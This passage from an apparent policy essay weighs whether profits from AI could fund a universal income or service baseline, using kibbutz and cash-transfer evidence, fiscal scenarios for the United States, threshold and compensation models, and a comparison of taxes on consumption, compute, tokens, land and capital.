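Oregon's Medicaid lottery had a less certain result. Baicker, Finkelstein and colleagues (2014) found no significant effect on employment or earnings, and could rule out a fall in employment of more than 4.4 percentage points. A small effect would make sense, because recipients valued the insurance at less than half of what the government spent on it, so it reduced their need for a wage less than the same amount of cash would have.

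Neither programme provided a whole baseline. People given a free flat still need money for food, and people given health insurance still need money for food and housing. Someone who received housing, food and health insurance might find it much easier to stop working.

### The kibbutz and the people who left

Israel's kibbutzim, the first of which dates from 1910, came closer to guaranteeing everything. A kibbutz is a community, originally a farm, whose members own its property together. For decades, kibbutzim provided members with homes, meals and schooling, and divided all income equally. An engineer who worked in the city handed over her salary, in effect a 100 percent tax, and received the same share as someone who washed dishes.

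Many kibbutzim borrowed heavily and could not repay their debts after interest rates rose sharply in 1985. Living standards fell, and in the 1990s a boom in Israeli technology companies raised what skilled members could earn elsewhere. The economist Ran Abramitzky used census records to follow 1,577 people who lived on kibbutzim in 1983. By 1995, 22 percent of them had left.

*The effect of redistribution on migration* (2009) found that members who left kibbutzim were more skilled than both the members who stayed and people who left other rural areas. They later earned more than otherwise similar people who had grown up in the city. People with low wages in the city were more likely to join a kibbutz, and new members had earned about a fifth less than people who didn't join, even though kibbutzim screened applicants.

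Kibbutzim had long made it hard to leave. Members had no house or savings of their own. For many years they were not free to go to college, and when kibbutzim relaxed this rule, they allowed subjects such as agronomy but not law, which would have been more useful elsewhere. Even so, although somewhat fewer members had university degrees than comparable Israelis in the cities, they had more years of schooling on average, which suggests that people will learn a good deal without extra pay.

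Abramitzky's *The Limits of Equality* reports that richer kibbutzim lost fewer people and could maintain more equality, because members who left gave up a more valuable share of the group's wealth. A country with a generous AI-funded baseline might keep its skilled people in the same way if emigrants lost their right to it.

### Schooling after the kibbutz reforms

From 1998, many kibbutzim began to pay members according to market wages and used part of those wages to guarantee a minimum income for older members and people with very low pay. The tax on extra earnings fell from 100 percent to between 20 and 50 percent. By 2004, only about 15 percent of kibbutzim still shared all income equally. The new system resembled the two-part proposal, except that the guarantee went only to people who needed it.

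Ending equal pay made education more financially valuable. In one kibbutz, every member received 8,661 shekels a month before the reform. Abramitzky and Lavy's *Supplement to “How Responsive is Investment in Schooling”* (2014) shows that average pay afterward was 7,980 shekels for people with no more than a high-school education and 10,060 for those with a master's degree.

To test whether students responded, Abramitzky and Lavy (2014), in *How Responsive is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies*, compared 74 kibbutzim that reformed between 1998 and 2000 with 33 that reformed in 2003 or 2004. The study covered about 1,700 students who started tenth grade in 1995 or 1996, before any of the reforms, and about 1,650 who started in 1999 or 2000, when only the first group was reforming. They measured how much more results improved in the early group than in the late one.

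| High-school result | Early group before the reform | Estimated effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 95.1% | +3.3 points |
| Average score in the national exams | 70.6 | +3.5 points |
| Earned the national certificate | 54.9% | +4.9 points, but possibly chance |
| Earned a certificate good enough for university | 51.6% | +6.0 points, on the edge of significance |

The comparison is convincing because the two groups had similar results beforehand. Most students also went to schools outside their kibbutz, so a change in teaching is an unlikely explanation. A check on two previous groups of students, whom the reform had not affected, showed no such improvement. By their late twenties and early thirties, students from the early group had also completed more education after high school, though they had shifted from universities towards other colleges.

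The reform also altered parents' incomes and weakened the feeling that members should study for the good of the community, both of which could have changed how hard students worked. When Abramitzky and Lavy adjusted for other changes to communal life, such as new charges for meals and electricity, the estimated gains became slightly larger. They concluded that higher pay for education had an effect of its own, though they could not fully separate it from the other explanations.

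The kibbutz results are good evidence against equal pay for everyone but much weaker evidence against a baseline, which alone does not remove the reward for skill the way equal sharing did. They do suggest that the taxes needed to fund a generous baseline could discourage learning, because the gains came mainly from kibbutzim that moved fully to market pay rather than from those that kept higher taxes and a wider safety net.

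Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Capitalist Kibbutz* (2022) found that kibbutz members' support for the safety net rose after the reform that paid more for skill. The researchers attribute the changes in members' attitudes to better living standards and a stronger work ethic. Members had been complaining about shirkers by the 1990s, so they may have been more willing to support others once everyone had a reason to work.

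### What a temporary payment can't show

Someone who receives payments for only three years has a good reason to keep her job, because she will need it when they end. OpenResearch recipients did more to look for work in the final year, and the employment gap between them and the comparison group seemed to narrow towards the end. A lifetime baseline would not run out, so people might work less. They might also train for longer, since three years of payments would not last through medical school.

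A trial also leaves most of society unchanged. If only a few people in a city receive money, their friends still go to work and employers can easily replace anyone who quits. Under a universal baseline, not working might become more acceptable, and employers might have to raise wages to attract staff. Landry (2024) adds in *Guaranteed Income Pilots* that pilots don't have to settle how to finance a permanent programme. Recipients in these trials got the money without paying higher taxes for it.

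Evidence on longer-lasting income is mixed. The Alaskan study found no fall in employment, but Corinth and Mayhew also cite one that found Alaskans worked somewhat less. They also cite research on American lottery winners, who reduced their earnings by 52 cents for every extra dollar of unearned income, nearly twice the household figure from the OpenResearch trial. But winners can spend the money over many years, so researchers usually have to assume how much of it counts as income in any one year.

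The most encouraging result for learning comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, which has paid its members a regular share of its casino profits since the 1990s. These payments are a useful small-scale comparison for a baseline funded by AI profits. Akee and colleagues (2010) found that the payments had no effect on whether parents worked. In the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year gave children about one more year of education by age 21. The study included only a few hundred Native American children, but it followed them long enough to see what happened after they left school.

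### Skills over several generations

Economic models can follow families for longer than any trial. In *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (2024), Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández simulated an American economy in which parents invest in their children's skills and young people decide whether to go to college. They then gave every household a yearly income at about the poverty line, paid for by higher taxes.

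In this model, most adults alive at the start would vote for the payment, especially older workers without degrees, but people born later would be better off without it. Higher taxes reduce the reward for skill, so families invest less in education and later generations earn less. The government then has to raise tax rates further to keep the payments the same.

Taxes don't always have this effect. Suppose a course costs a student 20,000 in lost wages and raises her later earnings by 40,000 in total. A 50 percent tax halves both amounts, so the course still pays back twice what it costs. If the course also has 10,000 in fees, which the tax doesn't reduce, she gains 10,000 overall without the tax. With the tax, her extra 20,000 in earnings only covers 10,000 in lost wages and 10,000 in fees. The effort of studying works the same way as the fees, because the tax doesn't reduce it either.

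A baseline funded by AI profits could avoid most of this problem, and free education would remove the fees. Daruich and Fernández also modeled automation, as a higher risk of being unable to find work. They concluded that a basic income might help as a temporary policy for people whose skills had become obsolete, while better education prepared later generations. But if AI eventually made most skills obsolete, education could not prepare those generations for work, and there would no longer be a reason to end the payments.

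### If AI does most of the work

The less of a country's income comes from human work, the less it loses when people work less. Suppose a baseline led everyone to work 10 percent less, roughly twice the fall in the OpenResearch trial. If wages made up half of national income and reflected what people produced, the country would lose about 5 percent of its income. At the 0.5 percent labour share that Restrepo's example eventually reaches, the same fall in work would reduce national income by about 0.05 percent.

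The effect on public finances would shrink too, since AI profits would not fall merely because someone retired early. When wages fund the baseline, people who stop working also stop paying for it. Bernhard and colleagues estimated that lost taxes and social insurance payments would add about 8 cents to the cost of each euro of basic income in Germany, though the true figure could be zero.

If free health care and childcare still depended on human staff, higher pay could relieve a shortage only if enough people had trained. The same applies to experienced professionals until AI can replace them. A country that introduced a baseline before then would have more reason to worry about a fall in training than about a slightly shorter working week.

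## Whether AI can pay for the baseline

Paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost roughly $3 trillion, according to Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs*. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). If the government took all of that revenue, it could fund the payments for about six days a year.

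That comparison understates the money available, because AI companies' sales are only a small part of what a government could tax. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company 1 million a year and can handle 10 million in extra business with the same staff. A tax on AI companies could reach only the 1 million. The other 9 million goes to the insurer's shareholders as profit, its staff as higher pay or its customers as lower premiums, and ordinary taxes on profits, wages and spending reach much of it. The relevant figure is therefore how much AI adds to the output of the whole economy, excluding benefits that nobody receives as income, such as free chatbots.

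### How much of the growth a baseline would take

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through four illustrative scenarios for the United States. They don't say how likely each one is.

In the first scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and everyone's income rises in proportion. Output is 5 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 16 percent higher after thirty. The second scenario has the same growth, but all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people. The third adds job losses that leave 2 percent fewer people in work. In the fourth, annual productivity growth rises by one percentage point, 6 percent fewer people have jobs, and owners of capital in the richest fifth receive the entire gain.

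A payment of $3 trillion is about 10 percent of American GDP. After thirty years of the first scenario, output would be 116 instead of 100, so a baseline costing 10 percent of GDP would cost 11.6, or 73 percent of the extra 16. The table shows the same calculation for the other dates and for the fourth scenario.

| | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output, first three scenarios | 5% | 10% | 16% |
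| Share of it that the baseline would take | 210% | 110% | 73% |
| Extra output, fourth scenario | 9% | 21% | 35% |
| Share of it that the baseline would take | 121% | 58% | 39% |

The baseline would cost a little less if its value stayed fixed while the economy grew, but recipients would then fall steadily behind everyone else. For this reason, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* recommends linking a basic income to total output or capital.

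Existing taxes would not raise nearly enough to pay for the baseline. The average American household pays 20.6 percent of its income in federal taxes, so the government would collect about 3.3 of the extra 16 in the first scenario, against a cost of 11.6. In the fourth scenario, it would collect about 5.3 of the extra 35, against a cost of 13.5.

The fourth scenario has more than twice the growth but raises much less than twice the revenue, because the United States taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only 15 percent of the extra income, compared with the 25.9 percent that the richest fifth pay on average. Returns on new equipment are taxed at only about 6 percent. Investors can defer tax on rising share prices until they sell, and their heirs owe no tax on gains made before they inherited.

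All four scenarios are modest compared with what transformative AI might do. If output doubled, the same baseline would take a fifth of the gain. If output rose tenfold, as Barnett and colleagues imagine, it would take about 11 percent. Growth on that scale would make a baseline easy to afford if the government could tax the gains.

### Other claims on the money

Existing government commitments will absorb some of the growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In the first scenario, Dynan and colleagues find that AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 percentage points, so debt would still rise to 136 percent.

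Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher tax revenue relative to GDP. Another 30 come from public spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. Congress has usually kept most other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that much of this saving may never appear. A politician who promised to use the saving to fund a baseline would be relying on pensions and spending on existing services to shrink relative to the economy.

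Their suggested responses depend on who gains. If growth went only to the rich, Congress could restore some of the higher tax rates of the mid-2010s and spend the money on means-tested benefits or on free and low-cost services for everyone, such as preschool, public transport and personal care for older people. They think services open to all might win more votes and carry less stigma, which is also an argument for universal basic provision. For people who lose their jobs, they consider longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance and training.

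Dynan and colleagues discuss UBI only under the fourth scenario, together with higher taxes on capital, public ownership of businesses and government jobs. Government jobs may be more popular than UBI. In a survey they cite, 12,000 Americans imagined a future in which machines do almost all paid work. Guaranteed public jobs were the first choice of 39 percent, and 31 percent chose a universal payment. Dynan and colleagues suggest care work for these jobs, because it needs little equipment and many older people will want care that they can't afford. The programme could supply part of the baseline and pay wages to the people who provide it.

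Timing is another difficulty. The futurist Martin Ford told Quartz that AI may become good enough to replace office workers before it is productive enough to raise growth much. In the first scenario, all the extra output after ten years would cover less than half of the baseline. Ford also fears that widespread layoffs among well-paid people, who account for a large share of consumer spending, could cause a recession and slow AI's development.

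A government could prepare by passing laws that take effect automatically. Dynan and colleagues mention one that would start public purchases of shares once capital's share of income passed a set level. They warn that if Congress waited until the change was obvious, the owners of capital might be powerful enough to block such a law.

### How capable AI would have to be

A more direct approach is to ask how good AI must become before a share of its profits could fund everyone. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, the latest version of the threshold model behind the estimate of five to six times existing automation, puts the central figure at 5.6. The threshold comes from this equation:

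threshold = [b / (Θ × (1 − c) × m)]^σ

Here b is the cost of the transfer as a share of GDP, which Nayebi sets at 0.11. Θ is the share of AI's income that the public captures through taxes or ownership, about 0.145 in the United States today. Running and supervising the AI uses a share c, about 0.6. The letter m combines several terms from the paper and equals the share of GDP that automated machines earn before AI improves them, about 0.14 if machines can do 42 percent of tasks. σ measures how easily the economy can replace one kind of task with another. Nayebi uses 0.66, and any value below 1 means that a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest.

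With these values, the expression in brackets is about 13.5, and raising it to the power of 0.66 gives 5.6. The table shows how the threshold changes with a smaller transfer or a larger public share. The last column divides the cost of the transfer by the part of AI's income that the public would receive.

| Transfer, share of GDP | Public share of AI's income after costs | Threshold | AI income needed, share of GDP |
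|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 11% | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 3.3 | 86% |
| 5% | 33% | 1.9 | 38% |

The top row is impossible because it requires AI to earn 190 percent of GDP, and GDP is everyone's income added together. If costs take 60 percent of AI's income and the public captures 14.5 percent of the rest, the public receives 5.8 percent of AI's income. Even if AI earned all of GDP, that share would pay for only about half of the transfer. If costs fell to 20 percent, AI would still have to earn 95 percent of GDP to pay for all of it.

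Another flaw in the model is that its output equation gives automated tasks more weight as AI improves, instead of making them easier to do. Better AI therefore lowers output unless firms also add machines. With the central values, doubling AI's capability while keeping the same machines and workers would cut output by about a third. None of the thresholds is a reliable guide to how good AI must become.

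Nayebi calls the model a stress test, not a forecast, and its main policy lesson holds despite these problems. The public's share of AI's income matters at least as much as AI's ability, and at today's share no amount of AI progress would pay for the baseline. The model also assumes that AI creates no new kinds of work. If it did, the government could tax those wages as well. Nayebi finds that a transfer would be easier to fund from a few dominant AI companies than from many competing ones, because the dominant companies would make larger profits. Nayebi doesn't recommend monopoly, however, since customers would pay for those profits.

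### Compensating only the people who lose

A less ambitious aim is to ensure that AI leaves nobody worse off. Jackson and Kanik model AI as something people build, and show that taxing the income from building it could achieve this. In their simplest case, half of all workers have skills useful for building AI, half do work that AI can replace, and both groups earn 100 at first. The table gives AI's productivity relative to the level at which firms begin to use it.

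| AI productivity | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders that restores the others to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% |

The tax rate rises at first, then falls because replaceable workers can't lose more than the 100 they started with, while the builders' pay keeps growing. Even when the rate peaks, the builders keep 150 after tax, so both groups do at least as well as before. Keeping the two groups' incomes equal would instead require the tax to keep rising, from 38 percent in the second row to almost 50 percent in the last.

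The builders represent anyone who supplies something scarce that AI needs, so the same reasoning applies to the owners of chips, land, energy and data. But if a single company controlled AI, a tax on its early profits would raise too little to compensate the workers it displaced. In one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, a profit tax is enough by itself only once AI is nearly six times as productive as when firms first adopted it.

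They also reach a different conclusion from Nayebi about monopoly. A monopolist makes larger profits but restricts the use of AI, so the economy produces less. With the right taxes, every group of workers would be better off if AI companies competed. Nayebi's result holds only if the government relies on taxing AI's profits and can't tax the incomes of everyone else who gains.

The main weakness of this scheme is that nobody in the model works less when taxes rise. Real AI engineers might retire early or move abroad, which would require a higher tax rate. Compensation is also a smaller task than a universal baseline, because it gives nothing to people whose incomes AI hasn't reduced.

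### What to tax

Wages are the main tax base in most rich countries, but taxing them can't fund a baseline if nearly all income comes from AI. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares the alternatives to taxing wages.

| Tax on | Who mainly bears it | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Shareholders, and also workers and customers if firms invest less | Moving profits to low-tax countries |
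| Capital gains | People who sell assets that have risen in value | Holding the assets until death, where heirs escape the tax |
| Compute | Owners of chips and data centres, then AI's customers through higher prices | Building data centres abroad |
| Tokens, the units of text that AI processes | People and firms that use AI | Using a foreign service, or running a model at home |
| Robots | Firms that use robots, and their customers | Buying machines that fall outside the legal definition |
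| Land | Landowners | Pressing for low valuations, since nobody can move the land |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including people who live on profits | Buying off the books, shopping abroad, or doing more at home |

Governments can tax profits without discouraging investment only to the extent that those profits include economic rent, which is any return above what investors need. If a tax takes only the rent from a data centre, investors still have a reason to build the next one. But officials can't easily tell rent from the reward for taking risks. When nine start-ups fail and the tenth makes a fortune, part of that fortune is the return people needed to expect before they would back all ten.

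Land is the classic safe thing to tax, because a tax can't reduce the amount of it. Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on land, radio spectrum and unique datasets to become more useful as more income goes to capital, but they warn that it is difficult to separate the value of land from the value of the buildings on it.

#### Why they favour taxing consumption

As long as people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax. It works like a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. Suppose someone has 125 in savings. If the state takes 20 percent, she can buy goods worth 100. If the state instead adds 25 percent to prices, she can still buy only goods worth 100 before tax. The rate is the same whenever she spends, so the tax gives her no reason to save less, whereas a tax on the return from her savings would.

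They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all American taxes. By the same method, a 15 percent tax would raise 10 percent of GDP. The United States could therefore fund the $10,000 payment without waiting for AI, if voters agreed. An adult who spent less than about $67,000 a year would receive more than they paid in the tax, and people who spent more would pay for the difference.

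That calculation leaves out exemptions and evasion. A consumption tax also discourages work, because each hour's pay buys about 13 percent less. This would do less harm as AI took over the work, but other problems would then matter more. For instance, a high tax on everything people buy encourages them to wash dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher, even if the machine is the better choice.

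#### Taxing AI itself

Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services sold to consumers but exempt businesses that use them in production. If a drug company had to pay tax on every token, it might use less AI and develop fewer medicines. They see taxes on compute and robots as a last resort while people remain the main consumers, because such taxes discourage investment. Their objection to these taxes also rests on a standard result in economics that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the disclosure in *Public finance in the age of AI*, though the company had no input into the analysis.

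Falling prices create another problem for token taxes. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If token prices fell as fast, a fixed charge per token that started at 10 percent of the price would be 130 percent of it a year later. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this, but its revenue falls with the price unless people use far more AI.

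Taxing compute has a similar weakness. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that the rent from a fixed stock of chips can disappear as each chip becomes more productive, unless computing capacity still limits how much AI people can use.

If AI systems eventually owned capital and reinvested their own earnings, people might never consume much of the economy's output, and a consumption tax would miss that share. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to managing a harvest, because taking more today leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4 percent of the AI systems' capital each year, equal to the rate at which people discount future income. If the capital grew by 20 percent a year before tax, it would still grow by about 15 percent after tax, as would the money for a baseline.

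### Whether AI makes the baseline cheap

All these calculations assume that the baseline takes a fixed share of GDP, but Suleyman argues that AI will make much of what people need so cheap that they require less money. To test this, suppose a household spends 2,000 a month, and AI makes advice, tutoring and software 13 times cheaper. In the last column, robots also halve the price of food, energy, transport and other goods.

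| Monthly spending | Before | With cheap AI services | With cheap AI services and goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Hands-on care | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Food, energy, transport and other goods | 700 | 700 | 350 |
| Advice, tutoring and software | 200 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,815 | 1,465 |

Cheap AI services cut the household's costs by about 9 percent. A second 13-fold fall in their price would save it only another 14 a month, because it already spends so little on them. If the rent then rose by 25 percent, the household's costs would return to their original level. Robots that made ordinary goods cheaper would help much more, but rent and care would then make up three-quarters of its spending.

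Even the fall from 200 to 15 is optimistic. Epoch AI's estimate is for the price of matching an old result. The price of reaching 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. But people tend to switch to better models as they appear, so their bills fall more slowly, if at all. Some advice will also stay expensive for as long as the law requires a qualified person to give it.

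Access to AI, however, is the one part of the baseline that a rich country could easily afford. At $20 a month, subscriptions for all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $65 billion a year, roughly 2 percent of the cost of the $10,000 payment. Suleyman's version of universal basic provision is therefore cheap because it covers only access to AI, and adding homes and care would make it expensive.

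#### Why care gets more expensive

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why some services become more expensive as an economy gets richer. Suppose a factory worker and a carer each earn 20 an hour. The factory worker makes ten toys an hour, so a toy costs 2, while an hour's care costs 20. New machines then let the factory worker make fifty toys an hour, and wages rise to 100. Toys still cost 2. The carer can't look after five people at once, but her employer has to pay her 100 or she will leave for the factory. An hour of care now costs as much as fifty toys, up from ten.

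Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, although nobody in the example is poorer, since the country can have as much care as before and five times as many toys. But care takes a growing share of spending, so a government that has promised it to everyone has to keep raising more money. Dynan and colleagues note that American health care costs have historically grown faster than GDP, and that higher insurance costs have tended to bring larger public subsidies. They expect machines to provide more personal care but think demand for human carers will stay high.

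Cost disease depends on wages rising in other sectors. If AI replaced most other workers, many of them would look for jobs in care, which could lower its price. Care would then cost a government less to provide, but far more people would need the baseline because they had lost their wages.

#### Whether rents would rise

Cheaper building would lower only part of the cost of housing, because buyers also pay for land. If a home costs 300,000 and half of that is for the land, robots that halve building costs would bring the price down to 225,000. This assumes the land still costs 150,000, but its price could rise, because people who spend less on other things may bid more for a good location.

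According to Song, land rents rise only if total spending on AI goods falls, however cheap each one becomes. Suppose a country has resources worth 1,000, and its people spend half as much on land as on the other things that AI doesn't make. If AI goods use up 400 of the resources, 600 remains for those other things, and land earns 300. If AI becomes so cheap that it uses only 100, then 900 remains and land earns 450. But if people respond to the lower price by using more AI, so that it still takes 400, land still earns 300.

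This result is theoretical, and Song has tested it only on simulated economies. The model also leaves out new construction, which could hold rents down. But it is right to focus on how much people spend on AI, because we can't tell from a falling price alone whether they will have more money left for housing. So far, spending on AI has grown even as its price has fallen, so this particular pressure on rents may not have started.

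If rents did rise, providing homes directly would not avoid the cost, because public landlords would have to pay more for new sites.
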